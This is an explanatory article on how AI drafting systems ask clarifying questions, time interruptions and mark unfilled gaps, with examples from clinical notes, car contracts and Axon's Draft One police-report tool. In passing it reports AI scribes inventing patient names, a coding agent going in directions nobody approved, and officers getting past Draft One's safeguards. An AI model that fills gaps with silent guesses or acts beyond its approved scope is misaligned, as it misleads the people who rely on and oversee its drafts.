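In one note, the system asked for the dose of Norvasc, a blood pressure drug. The simulated clinician replied, "No information on this," and completeness fell from 63.9% to 61.1%. The system should have left the text alone and, if the dose mattered, added a placeholder.

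### Wording the question

Hospitals already have detailed rules for such questions, because a badly worded one can lead a clinician to record a diagnosis the patient doesn't have. *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice (2026 Update)*, published by AHIMA and ACDIS, two US professional associations for people who work with medical records, also apply to questions that AI systems write.

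The guidelines require each question to present the evidence behind it and say where it appears in the record, without interpreting it. If the record gives a heart rate of 120, the question should state that number and not call it tachycardia (a fast heartbeat). Even a question's title must not suggest an answer, so "respiratory status" is acceptable but "acute hypoxic respiratory failure" isn't. Questions also must not mention payment.

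Multiple-choice questions may offer only answers that the evidence supports, plus a way to give a different answer. The system must not highlight a preferred option. Yes/no questions can clarify a diagnosis that is already documented, but should not introduce a new one. Open questions are allowed, though the associations prefer other formats because open answers can be hard to interpret.

AHIMA and ACDIS allow a question to offer a single named diagnosis followed by "other", which still seems rather leading because the named diagnosis is very easy to accept. A drafting system should offer at least two real options when the evidence supports them. It should also always accept "I don't know", which their guidelines require only for some yes/no questions.

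Here is how this could work for the car contract:

| Poor question | Problem | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you tell me more about the sale?" | The seller has to work out what is missing | "What price did you and Reed Thomas agree?" |
| "You're selling the car as-is, right?" | It steers the seller towards one answer | "Who pays if a fault appears after the sale: Reed Thomas, you, or have you agreed something else? If you haven't decided, I can leave this open." |
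| "When are the sale and the payment, and who insures the car until pick-up?" | It asks three things, and the seller may answer only one | "On what day does the sale take place? Your message gives December 20 only as the pick-up date." |

The system can send several questions in one message, as long as the seller can answer each one separately. It also helps to ask for things people can see or look up. In *Asking What Matters*, users could answer questions like "Which Python version?" more often than ones like "What is the optimal version?"

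Vague questions can look better in tests than they are. Deng and colleagues found that their model learned to ask whether the simulated customer had anything to add, because the customer would then reveal the next part of its goal. They had to make the simulated customer less forthcoming. A real seller who doesn't know that the contract needs a sale date would probably say no.

### Changing only what the answer affects

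Once the seller answers, the system has to put the answer into the contract without changing unrelated text. Cohen and colleagues told their model to preserve unaffected content, but some updates still made the output worse.

Repeated rewriting can badly damage a document. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), 19 models edited documents and then reversed each edit, so a perfect editor would have ended up with the original. After ten such pairs of edits, even the three best models, since replaced by newer ones, had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. These edits, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and merging them again, were much harder than inserting a price. But the damage built up gradually, and a contract that goes through five rounds of questions may also go through five rewrites.

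Giving a model editing tools may not be enough. The four models that Laban and colleagues tested did about six points worse on average with tools than without them, partly because they still tended to write out whole files. It is safer for ordinary software to control the update. The software can record which passages depend on each gap, let the model rewrite only those, and reject any change elsewhere. A new price may change only a single number, but a new sale date may also change the registration deadline, so the software has to include every passage that depends on the date. If the seller answers "I don't know", the software shouldn't call the model, and the placeholder can stay.

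## Choosing when to interrupt

Once a system has chosen its questions, it has to decide when to ask them. A clinician can answer a question about a dose in seconds while still thinking about the patient, but an hour later the same question interrupts somebody else's appointment. But if the system waits, it may write ten pages based on a wrong guess. Most of the earlier calculations used a fixed cost of $2 per question, but in practice the cost depends a lot on timing.

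### What interruptions do to people

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people worked faster when they were repeatedly interrupted. The 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager with a backlog of email, and each answered three sets of 12 emails. They worked on one set undisturbed. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged every two minutes with a question. The questions in one of these interrupted sets were about human resources, such as how many employees were in the department that day, and those in the other were about something else, such as how many hot dogs to buy for the company party.

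| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Average errors | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

Participants finished the emails about 10% faster with interruptions, not counting the time spent answering the supervisor, and made no more errors. They were faster partly because they wrote less, and Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. But their stress ratings rose by about a third after only 20 minutes or so, so a builder who measured only how long the work took would wrongly conclude that interruptions are harmless.

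Other experiments found that interruptions slow people down. In *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, Conard and Marsh gave 110 undergraduates a jigsaw puzzle. Those who worked undisturbed were 26% faster than those interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted several times. The two studies may disagree because someone answering email can write a shorter reply, while a jigsaw has a fixed number of pieces. If so, users who get too many questions may give shorter answers or skim the draft, and measuring how long they take won't reveal this.

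The difference between one interruption and several wasn't significant in the jigsaw study, so the first may cause most of the disruption. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) reports a Cardiff University experiment in which even a five-second interruption made people slower at the next step of a simple computer task. A yes/no question therefore delays people by more than the second it takes to answer.

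### When the question is about the person's own task

The supervisor's questions about human resources disrupted people as much as the ones about hot dogs. This result may not apply to drafting systems, whose questions are always about the document, because the supervisor's questions only shared a topic with the emails. Knowing how many people were in the department didn't help anyone reply to a message about internships, whereas a system that asks a seller for the price needs the answer to finish the contract. Mark and colleagues mention an earlier study in which interruptions that closely matched the task helped people, and another in which similarity made things worse.

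What the person is doing at the time probably matters more than the topic. These results apply almost fully to a seller who has gone back to other work, but most of them don't apply to one who is watching the contract appear on the screen, because that seller has no other task to go back to.

A study of programmers comes closer to drafting, because the interruptions were about the code the person was writing. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave 18 people three programming tasks, each with a different version of an assistant based on GPT-4, now an old model. One version mostly responded to requests. Another also offered help and edited code uninvited. The third did the same, but it used a moving cursor to show where it was working and let people attach conversations to particular lines.

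People rated the first version 1.6 out of 7 for disruption, the second 4.6 and the third 3.8. But they understood uninvited help faster, taking about 19 seconds to make sense of each response, compared with 35 seconds when they had to ask. The time to finish a task didn't differ significantly. Pu and colleagues conclude that the cursor and attached conversations reduced disruption, but the drop in ratings from 4.6 to 3.8 wasn't statistically significant.

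Pu and colleagues programmed a coding assistant to step in at particular moments, drawing on earlier research that found interruptions more disruptive during some parts of a task than others. Of its 398 interventions, people engaged with 53%, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive enough to dismiss or undo. Interventions at natural breaks generally worked best. People engaged two-thirds of the time when the assistant stepped in after they had run the program. But it also sent a message whenever they finished a block of code, often just to acknowledge it and offer more help, and they ignored about half of those messages.

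Interrupting people when they stopped typing worked badly, because people who stop typing are often thinking, so a drafting system shouldn't interrupt just because the user pauses. Better moments are just after the user makes the request, when the user opens the draft, or, for a clinician, between patients.

Pu and colleagues also report that writing planned code accounted for 33% of disruptions, the most of any stage, but also for 38% of all interactions, so people weren't unusually sensitive to interruption then. Debugging accounted for 26% of interactions but only 7% of disruptions. People who are stuck seem to welcome help, and a user who is waiting for a missing fact to finish a letter may also welcome a question.

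### Four schedules for one report

Suppose a caseworker at a housing charity asks a system for a 20-page report on damp in a block of flats, using a folder of inspection records. The system needs an hour to write it, and four gaps need the caseworker:

- Will the landlord or a court read the report? This determines the whole structure, and the system would guess wrong 40% of the time.
- Which tenants agree to have their names in it?
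- Which of two conflicting inspections of flat 12 is right? The system discovers the conflict 20 minutes into the work.
- Should the report ask for repairs, compensation or both? The caseworker can't decide this before seeing the findings.

Answering a question takes the caseworker one minute. If the caseworker has moved on to other work, the answer takes half an hour to arrive, and switching tasks costs three more minutes. If the system wrote for the wrong reader, it has to spend another hour on the report, and the caseworker has to spend 30 minutes reading it a second time. (All these figures are invented.)

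The system could follow one of four schedules:

1. **All questions first.** The system asks everything before it opens the folder. It can't ask about flat 12 yet, but it does ask six questions that the records would have answered. The question about compensation comes too early, so the caseworker has to answer it again later.
2. **Questions as they arise.** The system asks about the reader immediately, and stops work for each of the other three as it comes up. The question about compensation is again too early.
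3. **One batch after the first draft.** The system guesses the reader, leaves the other gaps open and asks all four questions with the finished draft.
4. **Drafting on while questions wait.** The system lists its questions in a side panel and keeps writing. The caseworker looks at the panel once, after half an hour, and answers everything except the question about compensation.

| Schedule | Caseworker's time | System's writing and waiting |
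|---|---|---|
| All questions first | 11 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Questions as they arise | 14 minutes | 150 minutes |
| One batch after the first draft | 16 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Drafting on while questions wait | 7 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Ask about the reader first, and the rest with the draft | 4 minutes | 60 minutes |

These are averages that exclude the first reading of the report, which every schedule requires. Stopping for each question is by far the slowest schedule. The single batch takes the most caseworker time, because four times in ten the caseworker reads 20 pages written for the wrong audience.

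The last row, which mixes schedules, does best on both measures. The caseworker is still at the screen when the system asks about the reader, so the question doesn't interrupt other work. Builders should therefore have the system look for gaps that affect the whole document within seconds of the request, before it does any long reading.

The side panel also works well if the caseworker looks at it. Otherwise, its questions become a batch after the first draft. The panel resembles an older proposal to drop notifications and let people check for new information when it suits them. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) point out that this reduces unexpected disruption but makes people work harder to keep track of what is new. A system could combine the panel with notifications by sending one only for a question that affects most of the document.

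### When to ask early and when to wait

If the system detects only after the caseworker has left that it can't identify the reader, it can still interrupt. Answering then takes the caseworker three minutes longer than answering the same question with the draft, while a wrong guess adds 30 minutes of rereading. Counting only the caseworker's time, interrupting is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong guess is above 3/30, or 10%, so the system should interrupt at 40%.

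The same calculation favors waiting to ask about tenants' names. They appear in a few places, so leaving them blank and filling them in later takes hardly any rereading. When to ask depends more on how much of the document relies on the answer than on how important the answer is. Naming a tenant without consent could do serious harm, but nothing is lost by asking later as long as the names stay blank.

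Early questions are useful even though a language model can easily rewrite a draft, because the person has to read the new version and may lose edits they made to the old one. Laban, Schnabel and Neville found that repeated rewriting can also damage text that should have stayed the same.

Some questions have to wait because the person doesn't know the answer yet. If the caseworker has to choose between repairs and compensation before seeing the findings, the system will treat a guess as a decision. People often find it easier to react to a text than to describe what they want. If a choice affects the whole document, though, waiting for the full draft could mean rewriting all of it. The system can instead show something small, such as an outline for each kind of reader or two versions of the opening paragraph, and get the decision in a minute.

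According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, can show its plan at the start so that the user can correct its course while it works. The interruption is minor because the user doesn't have to respond. But a user who isn't watching may never see the plan, so a system shouldn't treat the lack of a response as approval.

### What developers tell their models

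The rules AI companies publish for their models address many of the same questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks a model to look for missing information in files or on the web first, and to ask the user only if it is still uncertain. The model should then weigh how serious a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question. It should normally attempt the task unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear. Where possible, it should ask and start work at the same time, as in the fourth schedule.

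Two of OpenAI's examples show when it wants a model to ask and when to guess. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband, the model should ask about the tone and any special memories, because only the user knows these things and a generic card would be no use. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and invite a correction, because the user can easily spot and correct a wrong guess.

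This is the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those updates list no change to the rule on clarifying questions, but the August update removed some outdated guidance and made small edits, so builders should check the current wording.

For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the model may do, what it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants to book a business trip. The model lists what it will book, gives a budget and a deadline, says it will assume non-stop flights, and asks for a single go-ahead. A drafting system could do the same for the damp report: "I'll write for a court, leave the tenants' names blank, and mark any conflicts between inspections. Is that right?" One reply then settles several gaps, although a busy caseworker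 may say yes without reading carefully.

If another program will use the output, OpenAI tells the model to go ahead despite some ambiguity and return exactly the requested format. In one of its examples, a model asked to translate code makes an assumption about which environment the code will run in and states it in a code comment instead of asking. A letter has no hidden comments, so a builder who generates letters automatically should add a separate field for open gaps and have the software hold back any letter where that field isn't empty.

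Anthropic's rules are less detailed. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to find the most plausible reading of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when there is genuine ambiguity. They also list unnecessary questions on simple agentic tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, so they let the model decide what counts as genuine ambiguity, and a builder who wants predictable behaviour has to be more specific.

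### Ask first, or act and then report

Instructions for particular products can push much harder towards acting. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco quotes a passage from the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. (A system prompt is text the developer gives the model before the user's request.) According to the passage, the user isn't watching and can't answer during the task, so the agent should go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Milco found the passage in the program's files, but Claude Code apparently inserts it only under some settings.

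Other guidance also favors proceeding over stopping to ask. An unofficial copy of a prompt for Claude Code's automatic mode, on the site jixiaxue 知识库, tells the agent to prefer reasonable assumptions to questions. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a third-party summary, quotes Anthropic's advice to act once there is enough information, and recommends checking in with people without halting the work.

One good reason for this policy is that if an agent stops at midnight to ask a question, it may have produced nothing by morning. Another is that too many requests for approval make people careless. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything.

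Milco complains that the passage was false. Milco was watching and could have answered, while the agent went in directions nobody had approved. According to Anthropic's own guide to Claude Code, users can watch, redirect the agent or step away, but the passage is written as if they have always stepped away. A drafting system can often do better by checking for signs of the user, such as whether they have typed anything in the last minute. If there are none, it can post the question and continue with the parts that don't depend on the answer.

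Milco replaced the passage with a rule that the agent must ask the user to make every technical decision that has more than one defensible answer. That may suit someone who wants to control every step of a program. But a drafting agent that followed the rule would hand back almost every sentence, since there is nearly always another defensible way to write it.

The rule about reversible actions also works poorly for drafting. A draft is reversible until somebody sends it, so the rule would let an agent fill nearly every gap in a contract. But people can only reverse the choices they notice before they sign. The passage Milco quotes doesn't require the agent to list its assumptions, so it omits the reporting half of "act and then report".

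For unattended drafting, a builder could use an instruction like this:

If nobody answers the system's question, it should keep working on everything that doesn't depend on the answer. It should leave a blank for anything that a person must have seen, done or agreed to, and list any assumptions it makes elsewhere that affect the content. It should not send, sign or file the document.

Under this rule, the system can work through the night without presenting its guesses as settled, and the caseworker still decides in the morning. Asking first is still better when the user is present or when a wrong guess would waste most of the night's work.

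### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how asking and interrupting work out in a real product. Anthropic analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, so the models are no longer current. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic also had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their causes. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

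| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
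| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code most often stopped to let the user choose between approaches. An agent can often ask that kind of question well only after it has looked at the task, which supports waiting until there is something to show. Users most often interrupted to supply context that Claude Code lacked, which suggests that it also asked too little. But some of those interruptions will have corrected ordinary mistakes that no question would have prevented.

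The figures don't show whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary, and that features such as a planning mode may have affected how often it asked. Asking more on complex tasks is a good sign, but an agent could do that and still ask about the wrong things.

New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, users seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something went wrong.

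This way of working suits programming better than drafting. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, but a seller watching a contract appear on the screen may see a plausible date in a well-written sentence, with no error to show that it's wrong. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A drafting system therefore can't count on users to interrupt it at the right moment, and has to raise more of the gaps itself.

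Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default on several Claude Code plans, with a classifier that blocks risky actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that this was at least as safe as manual approval on every measure Anthropic tested, including in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result, though people who approve dozens of steps plausibly stop reading them. Automatic approval settles whether a system may act, but it doesn't provide missing facts. A classifier can judge whether deleting a file is dangerous, but it can't supply the price the seller agreed with Reed Thomas, so the system still needs to ask.

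If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each step. A drafting system could likewise count the assumptions it has made since it last heard from the user, and stop to ask after three that affect the same clause or ten in the whole document. By then, the user may no longer recognize the document as the one they wanted.

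## Marking what is left open in the document

If nobody answers a question before the draft is due, the document must show what is missing. In the earlier comparison of costs, a placeholder for the car's price remained in the signed contract 2% of the time when somebody read the draft and half the time when nobody did. The placeholder's wording and the software around it also affect how often it remains.

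### What a placeholder should contain

A seller who finds "[TBC]" after "The price is" knows what to supply. The same mark halfway through a clause on defects is much less helpful. A usable placeholder gives the missing item, the reason it is open and the person who can supply it:

"The sale takes place on [OPEN 2: date of sale. The seller's message gives only the pick-up date. Seller to supply]."

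Without the reason, a seller in a hurry might copy in December 20. The software uses the label "OPEN 2". The fixed word makes every mark easy to find, and the number links the mark to a record of the gap. If the sale date appears in three clauses, all three marks carry the number 2 and one answer fills them. Matching blanks by number is safer than matching them by their wording. Sprowl's prototype merged unrelated blanks because they began with the same eight characters.

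A placeholder should never look like a real value. Readers can mistake a price of "$0.00" or a buyer called "John Smith" for the actual answer, and a search for brackets won't find either. The wording also shouldn't presuppose an answer. In a police report, "[describe the driver's signs of intoxication]" implies that there were some, whereas "[officer: what, if anything, did you notice about the driver's speech and balance?]" allows the officer to answer "nothing".

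It also helps to put the mark inside a sentence that is incomplete without it. If somebody deletes the mark from the example above, the contract reads "The sale takes place on ." and is visibly incomplete. If the mark is a sentence of its own, deleting it leaves no sign that anything is missing.

### Other ways to mark a gap

| Mark | In the car contract | Main advantage | If the mark gets lost |
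|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | "The price is [OPEN 1: price. Seller to supply]." | Nobody can mistake the clause for a finished one | A hole remains |
| Flagged assumption | "The sale takes place on December 20, 2024 [assumed from the pick-up date; please confirm]." | The draft is usable at once | The guess remains and looks like a fact |
| Margin comment | Beside the as-is clause: "You haven't told me who pays for defects." | There is room to explain | The clause remains and looks agreed |
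| List of open points | At the top: "Still open: price, date of sale, defects." | The seller sees how much is left to do | The text gives no sign that anything is open |

Comments can disappear when someone pastes the text into an email or prints it, and people delete flags to tidy up. Placeholders are therefore the best choice for gaps where a wrong value would do serious harm. Comments and lists work better as additions. The software should generate the list from the same records as the placeholders, because a list kept by hand soon goes out of date.

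Lawyers already mark open points with square brackets. Empty brackets, or brackets around a black dot, stand for a missing detail. Brackets around words, as in "[as-is]", usually mean that the parties haven't agreed on those words yet. Lawyers can tell the two uses apart, but software that searches for brackets finds both, along with every altered word in a quotation. This is another reason to use a fixed word as the marker.

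Clinical software can be stricter. In Epic, a widely used medical records system, templates mark each missing detail with three asterisks. Clinicians press a key to jump from one set to the next, and the software can block them from signing while any remain. This keeps unfilled marks out of the record, but the software checks only that the asterisks are gone, so a clinician can delete them without examining the patient and still sign.

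### How Draft One uses placeholders

Axon, which makes Tasers and many of the body cameras that US police wear, sells a program called Draft One that drafts police reports. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of users in Michigan. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the process works like this:

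1. The software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera.
2. The officer enters the type of incident, the level of any charge, and whether there was an arrest.
3. The program suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type them, dictate them or skip this step.
4. A language model writes the narrative. Where the audio didn't provide necessary information, it leaves a bracketed [INSERT] statement.
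5. The officer edits the draft and types their name under a statement that it matches their recollection.

The INSERT statements are necessary because a transcript leaves out whatever the officer saw, smelled or decided without saying it aloud. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Axon staff, gives another reason for them. Officers have to edit each INSERT statement before they can go on, which is meant to make them read and correct the rest of the draft too.

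The suggestions in step 3 are questions, and they appeared in the May 2026 guide. Asking them before the draft exists helps with testimony, because the officer answers from memory instead of from a plausible narrative. But officers can skip the step with one click.

EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out in a July 2025 investigation that officers can also quickly delete the INSERT statements. Axon says the error message appears if a report still contains one, so deleting them would avoid it. Sometimes deletion is right, for example if the statement is about clothing that doesn't matter to the case. A better check would require the officer to either fill in the answer or select "not relevant" or "I didn't notice", because a prosecutor may need to know why a detail is missing.

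Departments can turn on two further safeguards. One inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. The other requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, which the department sets between 10% and 40%. Replacing an INSERT statement counts towards that minimum, but deleting one doesn't. This rule is sensible, but it has no effect in departments that set no minimum. The absurd sentences seem less useful, because an officer can spot them while skimming, so removing them is poor evidence of having checked who said what.

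Software also has to apply its checks to every way text can leave the program. Officers whose department uses another company's records system copy the text into that system. They have to sign before copying the whole draft, but Axon lets them copy up to half of it without signing, in pieces of up to 250 characters.

### Why nobody could measure the edits

According to EFF, Axon told the police department in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times. Outsiders had no good way to look for more cases because Draft One kept so few records. In the version EFF examined, the first draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, and the logs recorded little more than that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement.

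An Axon product manager said this was "by design", to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version they type. The comparison is weak because everything in a typed draft comes from the officer, while a statement in a Draft One report that the suspect made a threatening gesture might come from the officer or the model.

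Without the first drafts, nobody could count how many INSERT statements officers had filled or deleted, or how many of the model's mistakes they had corrected. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it couldn't list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County found more than 3,000 by searching for the program's name, but the search worked only because the office required a disclosure in each report.

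### What California and Utah require

California's SB 524 became law in October 2025. California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which contains its rules, was in force and up to date in late August 2026. It requires police departments to make sure that:

- the report names the AI program and discloses that AI wrote all or part of it;
- the officer signs to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true;
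- the department keeps the first AI draft for as long as the report itself;
- an audit trail identifies the person who used the AI and any footage it drew on.

The law also provides that a draft doesn't count as an officer's statement. It has no requirements for placeholders, so a department could comply fully even if its officers deleted them all.

The original bill went further and would have made departments keep every interim version, according to the president of a police lobbying group who objected to it (KVPR, 2025). The first draft and the final report are enough to show which placeholders survived and which text changed, but not how long an officer looked at each.

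Axon has since added a setting, off by default, that saves the first draft. With it on, a department should be able to count how many INSERT statements its officers replaced and how many they deleted. But Axon doesn't store what officers type or dictate in step 3, so if the saved draft contains a detail that isn't in the audio, a reviewer can't tell whether the officer supplied it or the model made it up. A builder should save that input along with the draft.

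The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is weaker. In effect since May 2025, it requires a department policy, a disclaimer in each report and the author's certification that they checked the report for accuracy, but it doesn't require anyone to keep a draft.

Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a bill that did not pass, would have filled part of this gap by requiring departments to publish which safeguards their software offered, including planted errors and minimum edits, and whether officers could turn them off. The state Senate passed it 28–0, but the House ended the bill by striking its enacting clause on March 6, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

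### The case for Draft One and the case against

Axon's 2025 brochure *Draft One* argues that its report-writing program frees officers for work in the field and improves grammar and clarity, while a human stays responsible for every report. A manager told Fortune (2024) that Axon turns down the model's "creativity dial" so that it embellishes less than ChatGPT does. Axon disables the program by default for felonies and incidents with an arrest.

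Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of reports, one written with the system and one without. The experts didn't know which was which. The assisted reports scored higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The two higher scores may be partly luck, since the researchers compared six ratings. They report no rating for accuracy, which matters most if the main worry is that a model filled a gap wrongly.

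Writing for the ACLU, a civil liberties group, Stanley (2024) argues in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* that reading an AI draft can change what an officer remembers. The recording and the officer's memory are separate pieces of evidence, but a report the officer has only lightly edited may be little more than a summary of the recording. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, similarly describes officers who fill in a few blanks and submit the result as the official account.

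This is a serious objection to placeholders for testimony. The officer adds one observation at an INSERT statement, but only after reading several hundred words in which everything else seems settled. Stanley recommends that officers record their own account first and let software transcribe and tidy it. Draft One allows something similar, since officers can dictate a narrative without selecting any footage, but it doesn't keep the dictation, although Stanley recommends keeping it.

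Stanley also reports that Axon's safeguards were unpopular with customers. The company's chief executive said most agencies didn't want planted errors, and other executives said most active agencies were using the program for all incidents. Those statements date from 2024, and no one has published newer figures on how many departments use each setting.

### Whether the drafts save time

Axon claims to cut writing time in half, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). The favourable figures come from officers' own estimates.

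| Where | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Collins, Colorado | Officers' estimates | 82% less time |
| Users of Axon's system | Officers' estimates | 22 minutes saved per report, or 42% |
| Manchester, New Hampshire | Time stamps in a randomized trial | No improvement |
| Anchorage, Alaska | The department's three-month trial | No significant saving |

The Manchester result comes from *No Man's Hand* (2024), a trial with 85 officers by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues. According to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (July 2026), officers spent a lot of time removing irrelevant material, correcting mistakes and adding facts the draft had missed. Many still believed the program made them faster. Manchester stopped using it in 2024. EFF reports that in Anchorage, the time officers spent reviewing drafts reduced the time they saved on writing.

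These trials tested older versions, and a newer model may need less correction. But anyone who builds a drafting system should worry that most of the time a user saves may come from reviewing the draft less, if reviewing it properly takes about as long as writing it.

### Errors that leave no blank

Techdirt also describes two kinds of mistake that became public in 2026. In Heber City, Utah, an AI-generated report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. In Lafayette, officers spent seven months testing Form One, another Axon product, which fills in names and addresses on report forms. It got names and number plates wrong even when people said them clearly, and one officer wrote that a 30-second form now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product.

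The frog is the less dangerous error because anyone who reads the report will notice it, whereas a wrong number plate looks like any other. The wrong plate may also take more work than a blank, since the officer has to check it and notice that it's wrong before doing the work the blank would have required.

If a draft attributes a witness's words to the suspect, the error is just as hard to spot, because the sentence is complete and no placeholder appears. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, ran experimental systems on 27 difficult recordings from British police cameras. The best system attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, and 13.6% of the events it reported weren't supported by the recordings. Police don't use these systems, which analyse the picture as well as the sound, so their error rates are weak evidence about Draft One.

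### Whether reviewers catch wrong values

Doctors who review AI drafts miss many errors. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors answer simulated patient messages using AI drafts, a few of which contained deliberate errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The study was small, and the doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk. But they were reviewing short texts in their own field, and a seller reading a contract is unlikely to do much better.

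Police supervisors may sense a problem in a report and still approve it. In a 2026 study that the ACLU describes, 92 officers ranked sergeant or above rated 80 reports, 20 of which were drafted with Draft One. The officers couldn't tell which reports were AI-assisted, but they rated those reports lower on accuracy, enough to move an average report from the 50th to about the 36th percentile. They approved both kinds at the same rate. They also rated other qualities, and there was no reliable difference overall, so the accuracy result needs the same caution as Axon's results on terminology and coherence. The ratings also measure how accurate the reports seemed, not how well they matched the recordings.

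Since people don't check everything equally well, a system could highlight the values most likely to be wrong. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested two ways of choosing what to highlight with 30 programmers using AI-written code (*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, 2023). Highlighting the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the tokens that a programmer was most likely to edit, as predicted by a separate model, led to faster work and more targeted edits.

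A builder could train a similar predictor on edits to past contracts. It might learn that sellers often change the date of sale and hardly ever change the model of the car. But edits show only the mistakes people noticed, so high-stakes clauses also need either a fixed rule or some training examples from values that staff checked at random.

### Do placeholders distract from the rest?

A placeholder might make people read more carefully, as Kulkarni and colleagues intend, or it might draw their attention away from the rest of the text. They don't report a test comparing drafts with and without INSERT statements, so the question is open. Radiologists call a related problem satisfaction of search: after finding one abnormality, they are more likely to miss another. A key that jumps from blank to blank can make this worse, because it lets a user complete the document without reading the text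 between them. The blanks also suggest that the system can detect its own gaps, which makes the unmarked text look checked.

Even so, moderate distraction wouldn't justify filling important gaps silently. Suppose the car contract has ten filled values, each 95% likely to be right, and each error the seller misses costs $100. A seller who catches half of the errors has an expected loss of $25. If placeholders are so distracting that the seller catches only 30%, the loss rises to $35. That extra $10 is far less than the $101 it would cost to fill in the price at 60% confidence, but more than it is worth to mark the greeting of an email.

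The simplest remedy is to make the same key also stop at important values that are already filled in. When the seller reaches the registration number, the software can show the document the number came from and ask the seller to confirm it. This works only for a handful of values, because people soon start confirming without looking.

### How marking fails and what to look for

| Failure | Signs | Likely remedy |
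|---|---|---|
| Marks remain in the final document | Recipients ask what a bracket means; a search of sent files finds "OPEN" | Block every way of sending or exporting the document |
| People delete marks unread | Deletions far outnumber answers, or several marks disappear within seconds | Ask for a reason when somebody deletes a mark |
| There are too many marks | Answers get shorter down the page; "n/a" appears often | Settle small points by rule and group related gaps |
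| Trivial points have marks while important guesses are silent | People correct unmarked text more often than they fill in marks | Choose marks by the cost of an error, not by how unsure the model is |

The last failure is the hardest to notice because the draft looks careful. If the system marks the seller's middle name and the colour of the car as open in a contract, the seller may not suspect that it chose the as-is clause without asking. The scribes in Fox and colleagues' census made silent guesses of this kind when they invented patients' names.

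### A check before release

Software can run most of this check whenever somebody tries to sign, send, copy or export the document:

1. Go through the record of gaps. Each one needs an answer, wording that avoids it, or a named person who has decided to leave it open.
2. Search the text for leftovers, including brackets, asterisks, "TBC", "INSERT", dummy values and hidden comments.
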